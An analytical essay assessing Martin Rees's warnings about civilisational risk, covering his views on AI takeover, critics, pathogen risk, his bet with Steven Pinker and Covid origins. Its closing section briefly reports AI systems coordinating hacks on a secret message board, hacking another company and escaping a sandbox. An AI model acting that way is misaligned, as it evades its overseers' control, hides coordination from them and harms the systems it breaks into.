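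Since then Rees has become more doubtful about a machine takeover. In November 2024, Kundu's *Professor Lord Martin Rees on artificial intelligence* summarised a short video in which Rees called the hype exaggerated and said it was better to worry about things going wrong than about a superintelligence taking over. He argued that technologies tend to advance quickly and then level off. For example, the first Moon landing came only 12 years after the first satellite, but human spaceflight has made little progress since. In 2017, however, he gave reasons for such slowdowns that weaken the comparison with AI. He said human spaceflight had stalled because governments stopped paying for it and supersonic travel because there was no economic demand, whereas AI had plenty of commercial money behind it.

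Rees appeared on the podcast Keen On America some time after Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern AI, won the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics. The host's summary quotes Rees as "very skeptical" of AI takeover scenarios. He was more afraid of engineered pathogens and of a failure in the networks that control electricity and the internet, which he thought could bring society down within "two or three days". Despite his doubts about superintelligence, he said that the prospect of a catastrophe in the next 10 or 20 years was perhaps higher than it had ever been. Kundu's summary and the podcast's are both second-hand, but they agree with each other and with the order of dangers in his lectures.

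In *Why AI could be our best soldier in the war*, an undated article for BBC Science Focus, Rees wrote that AI "may be hard to control". But the catastrophes he listed that could cut off humanity's future were biological, environmental and cyber. He wrote hopefully of AI as the means by which intelligence might spread through the galaxy.

Rees was still discussing AI in June 2026, when a Lords committee considered an AI Regulation Bill. According to Parallel Parliament's *Lord Rees of Ludlow debates involving the Department for Business and Trade* (2026), he welcomed machines that supplement or replace people in routine legal work, accountancy and even surgery, and said their use clearly needed national regulation. He then asked peers to keep their minds "open, or at least ajar" to larger changes, a phrase he had used since 2014.

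## How the warnings have stood up to criticism and events

Reviewers challenged *Our Final Century* as soon as it appeared. In *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, a review for the Independent, Turney (2003) called the book's best-known number, its fifty-fifty estimate, "eye-catching, but pretty much guesswork". He did not find this reassuring, because he thought most of the dangers were "zero-infinity" risks, which have a very small chance of causing something extremely bad.

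Rees (2015) more or less conceded the point in *How soon will robots take over the world?*, where he called scientists "rotten forecasters", often worse than science-fiction writers. His best defence is that the case for precautions doesn't depend on the exact figure. If the chance of a collapse this century were 5% and not 50%, it would still make sense to monitor laboratories that handle lethal pathogens. This justifies the precautions, but it doesn't support the 50% estimate. Turney's description shows another problem with the estimate, since a handful of very small chances can't add up to a half. Most of Rees's 50% has to come from the dangers he considers likely, above all engineered disease, so the estimate depends heavily on his view of biotechnology.

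Tickell had greater faith in human good sense, "at least once the problems are recognised", and pointed out that earlier prophecies of doom had failed. Rees acknowledged one such failure in *Some Thoughts on 2050 and Beyond*, where he said that the gloomy population forecasts of the late 1960s had proved wrong because food production kept up. But he doubts that recognising a problem is enough. He told Undark that climate policy requires people to make sacrifices now for others in remote places 50 or more years ahead, and that governments will give it less priority unless a popular movement, like the one against slavery, forces them to act.

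Covid-19 partly supported both men's views. Scientists produced vaccines within a year, but governments were poorly prepared for a danger that experts had warned about for decades. The failed prophecies are weaker evidence against the warnings than they seem, because if society had collapsed, nobody would be left to assess the predictions.

In *End of the world?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Robert Park of the University of Maryland objected that engineered pathogens, runaway nanomachines and superintelligent computers "don't yet exist and may never do so". He saw zero risk of "grey goo", in which tiny robots turn the world into copies of themselves. Bacteria are already tiny machines that copy themselves, he wrote, and they haven't consumed the Earth because they run out of food and can't travel far to find more.

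Rees answered in the book by multiplying the odds of a disaster by the number of people it would kill. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people equals 8,000 deaths on average, which is worth some effort to prevent. But the one in a million is also a guess, and anyone can imagine a disaster bad enough to outweigh tiny odds. Park added that caution harms people too. If HIV had appeared ten years earlier, he argued, scientists could not have identified the infection until patients had full-blown AIDS, and the epidemic would have been far worse. Rees's calculation can't show whether to slow research unless someone also estimates the harm the delay would do.

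Later events strengthened Rees's case on pathogens, though not on grey goo, which remains imaginary. The evidence includes the influenza experiments he often cites and a 2018 report by a team in Edmonton, Canada, that it had synthesised horsepox, an extinct virus. That work implied that someone could make smallpox as well.

### Estimating the odds of something that has never happened

The lack of a disaster so far sets only a loose limit on the risk. At a yearly risk of 6%, the chance of 50 safe years is about 5%, so half a century of genetic engineering without a catastrophe makes a risk that high hard to believe. But at 0.7% a year, roughly what the fifty-fifty estimate implies, the chance would be 70%. The record is therefore weak evidence against Rees, particularly if the technology is becoming more dangerous.

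Smaller accidents are more informative. An influenza strain that had circulated in the 1950s returned in 1977 and caused a pandemic. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity*, the leading explanations are a laboratory accident and an escape from a vaccine trial. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus leaked from the Pirbright laboratory in Surrey and caused a serious outbreak. Evidence about deliberate attacks is scarcer. The Rajneeshee cult made 751 people ill in Oregon in 1984 but killed no one, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five. These cases show that pathogens escape and that people use them as weapons, but extrapolating from hundreds of victims to a million takes a good deal of guesswork.

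Experts disagree most about risks with the least history to go on. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* compared specialists in biological risk with "superforecasters", who had predicted accurately on other subjects. The two groups nearly agreed on the chance of a catastrophe from a natural pathogen, with median estimates of 0.85% and 1%. For human extinction from an engineered pathogen, the specialists' median was 1%, a hundred times the superforecasters' 0.01%. Both groups expected, on average, fewer than one laboratory escape killing at least 1,000 people by 2050. Rees had bet on a disaster with a million victims by 2020, though his bet also covered attacks.

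### The bet with Steven Pinker

Rees made a bet in 2002 for a series of long-term wagers connected with Wired magazine. In his book, as quoted by New York Press' *Smile!*, he staked $1,000 that by 2020 "an instance of bioerror or bioterror will have killed a million people". Turney reported that Rees hoped to lose but thought he would win.

The terms on the Long Bets website were easier to meet. There Rees predicted that one attack or accident with a dangerous organism would cause a million casualties within a six-month period beginning before the end of 2020. The detailed rules said the casualty count should ideally include victims who needed hospital treatment, as well as those who died.

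Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who has written two books on the decline of violence, poverty and disease, took the other side of the bet in 2017. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, a New Statesman article he wrote with Pinker, Rees (2021) put the stake at $400, with the winnings going to charity. Ahuja (2018), in *Reasons to be cheerless*, put it at $200, perhaps because she counted only one man's share. She also wrote that Rees had calculated a 50% chance of the disaster they bet on, apparently confusing the bet with his estimate of civilisation's chances.

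Rees argued that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. Pinker replied that very few people want senseless destruction, and that fewer still have the knowledge and discipline to engineer a superbug. He also thought that gloomy forecasts seem more credible than they are because people treat pessimists as serious and optimists as complacent. Rees answered that even one successful attack would be too many if the damage spread worldwide. That is a good reason to take precautions, but it doesn't show that an attack is likely to succeed by a particular date.

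Covid-19 caused far more than a million casualties, but Rees's bet with Pinker excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on where the virus came from. Pinker would not have accepted the bet without that exclusion. When the bet came due in the first week of January 2021, most experts thought the virus had passed from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner. But he and Rees immediately agreed that they could not dismiss a leak of an altered virus from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and they postponed settling the bet.

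In 2022 they agreed that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two of 11 listed public health agencies had said that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. The science writer Matt Ridley, who favours the leak theory and is a friend of both men, described the rule in the Spectator in December 2024. He expected none of the agencies to say this. Most had expressed no view, one was Chinese, and Public Health England no longer existed.

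Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*, a letter to the same magazine, explained that he and Rees had taken the criterion and deadline from the forecasting site Metaculus because their own terms were too vague. He wrote of "my winning the bet" but accepted that this "does not resolve the scientific question". He and Ridley both wrote before the deadline, when the win was still expected and no payment had been completed.

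Neither man's stated belief matched the expected result. Rees told Ridley that the "odds have tilted in favour of the lab-origin of the virus", and Pinker put the probability of a leak at 0.6. Under the rule, the result depended on whether health agencies would commit themselves in public, and they had many reasons not to.

### What the origin of Covid-19 would change

The dispute has continued since the deadline. Twenty-three members of a World Health Organization advisory group wrote that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, in an article reproduced in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*. They had delivered their report in June 2025 after nearly three and a half years of work. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a leak as the true origin. The CIA considers a leak more likely, but with low confidence.

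In *The great Covid reckoning*, an opinion piece for UnHerd, Parenti (2026) reported that a former adviser at the American infectious-disease institute had pleaded guilty to conspiring to evade public-records laws by hiding emails. His correspondents included the head of a group that had funded research at the Wuhan institute. The plea is evidence that he concealed his correspondence, but it is not evidence of where the virus came from.

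In a 2024 study that *Biosafety and Biosecurity* cites, most experts thought Covid-19 likely had a natural origin, while about a fifth put more than a 50% probability on another explanation. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446* reported in August 2026 that superforecasters favoured a natural origin at about the same rate as two years earlier. The blog's author had won $250,000 by betting that their views would not switch. He admitted that he was betting at least as much on the fact that decisive evidence rarely appears four to six years after an event, so their steady views may only mean that nothing conclusive turned up.

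The answer greatly affects how well Rees's forecast performed. If he had thought a disaster of this kind 60% likely by the deadline and Pinker had thought it 10% likely, a laboratory origin would favour Rees's view by six to one (0.6 divided by 0.1). A natural origin would favour Pinker's view, but only by a little over two to one (0.9 divided by 0.4), because Rees would have allowed a 40% chance of losing.

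The Covid-19 pandemic tested Rees's claim to Tucker that hospitals would be overwhelmed before 1% of the population caught a new disease, and that social order would then break down. The virus infected far more than 1% of people in many countries and overwhelmed hospitals in several places, including northern Italy, but social order generally held. Rees could fairly answer that a deadlier disease might have a different effect, but modern societies coped better with this one than he had led Tucker to expect.

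### AI in 2025 and 2026

Rees set no deadline or stake for his warnings about AI, so nobody can score them the way they can score the bet. But some events of 2025 and 2026 bear on what he said about accidents, the order of the dangers and the speed of change.

In August 2026 Astral Codex Ten listed several cases of AI systems getting out of control. OpenAI disclosed that its own rogue AIs had created a secret message board to coordinate hacks. Meta reported that one of its AIs had hacked another company, and the AI company Moonshot reported that an AI had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running software safely.

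Rees had told Tucker to expect "error as well as terror", and an AI that goes rogue counts as an error. But he worried mainly about breakdowns that spread across the world, as the 2008 financial crisis did, and these intrusions caused nothing on that scale. A closer match is the blackout of August 2003, which spread from a small disruption in Ohio across the north-eastern United States and into Canada, and put out the lights in Park's office in Maryland. Most people had power again within two days, so even that blackout was too short to test Rees's later claim on Keen On America that a network failure could bring society down in "two or three days".

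The intrusions also show that AI systems can get round the limits their makers set, which bears on Rees's question in 2015 about whether machines would "remain docile". He imagined a computer that developed a mind of its own and infiltrated the internet. He gave no date for such a machine, and a few hacks are far from manipulating the rest of the world, so these cases don't count as something he foresaw.

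Events count more clearly against the order in which Rees expected the dangers to arrive. In his lectures he expected trouble from biotechnology and cyber-attacks within 10 or 15 years, and usually expected machines to escape control later. By 2026 AI systems were themselves breaking into computers, so part of the danger he had expected later arrived alongside the nearer one. Rees also treated "AI and cyber" as a single threat, which has held up better than his separate timetable for AI. None of this affects his decision to put engineered disease first.

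The strongest evidence against Rees concerns how fast AI is improving. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. It calls this the model's "time horizon". In March 2025 it found that the horizon on its tasks, which are mostly software tasks, had doubled about every seven months for six years and reached about an hour. Even if the pace never increased, the horizon would reach a working year, about 2,000 hours, in 2031.

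In 2015 Rees sided with the "cautious amongst us", who expected machines to take centuries to transform human life, though he acknowledged that others expected it within decades. Given METR's figures, centuries now looks much too slow for intellectual work. The figures can't refute his whole view, because they don't measure how well robots handle the physical world, where Rees in 2019 still found machines clumsier than children, or whether humans will merge with computers. His view of computer coding in the same 2019 lecture was more accurate, as he listed it among the jobs that machines would supplement, if not replace.

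METR's measurements showed no sign of the levelling-off that Rees predicted in 2024, though six years of steady growth can't show how long the growth will last.
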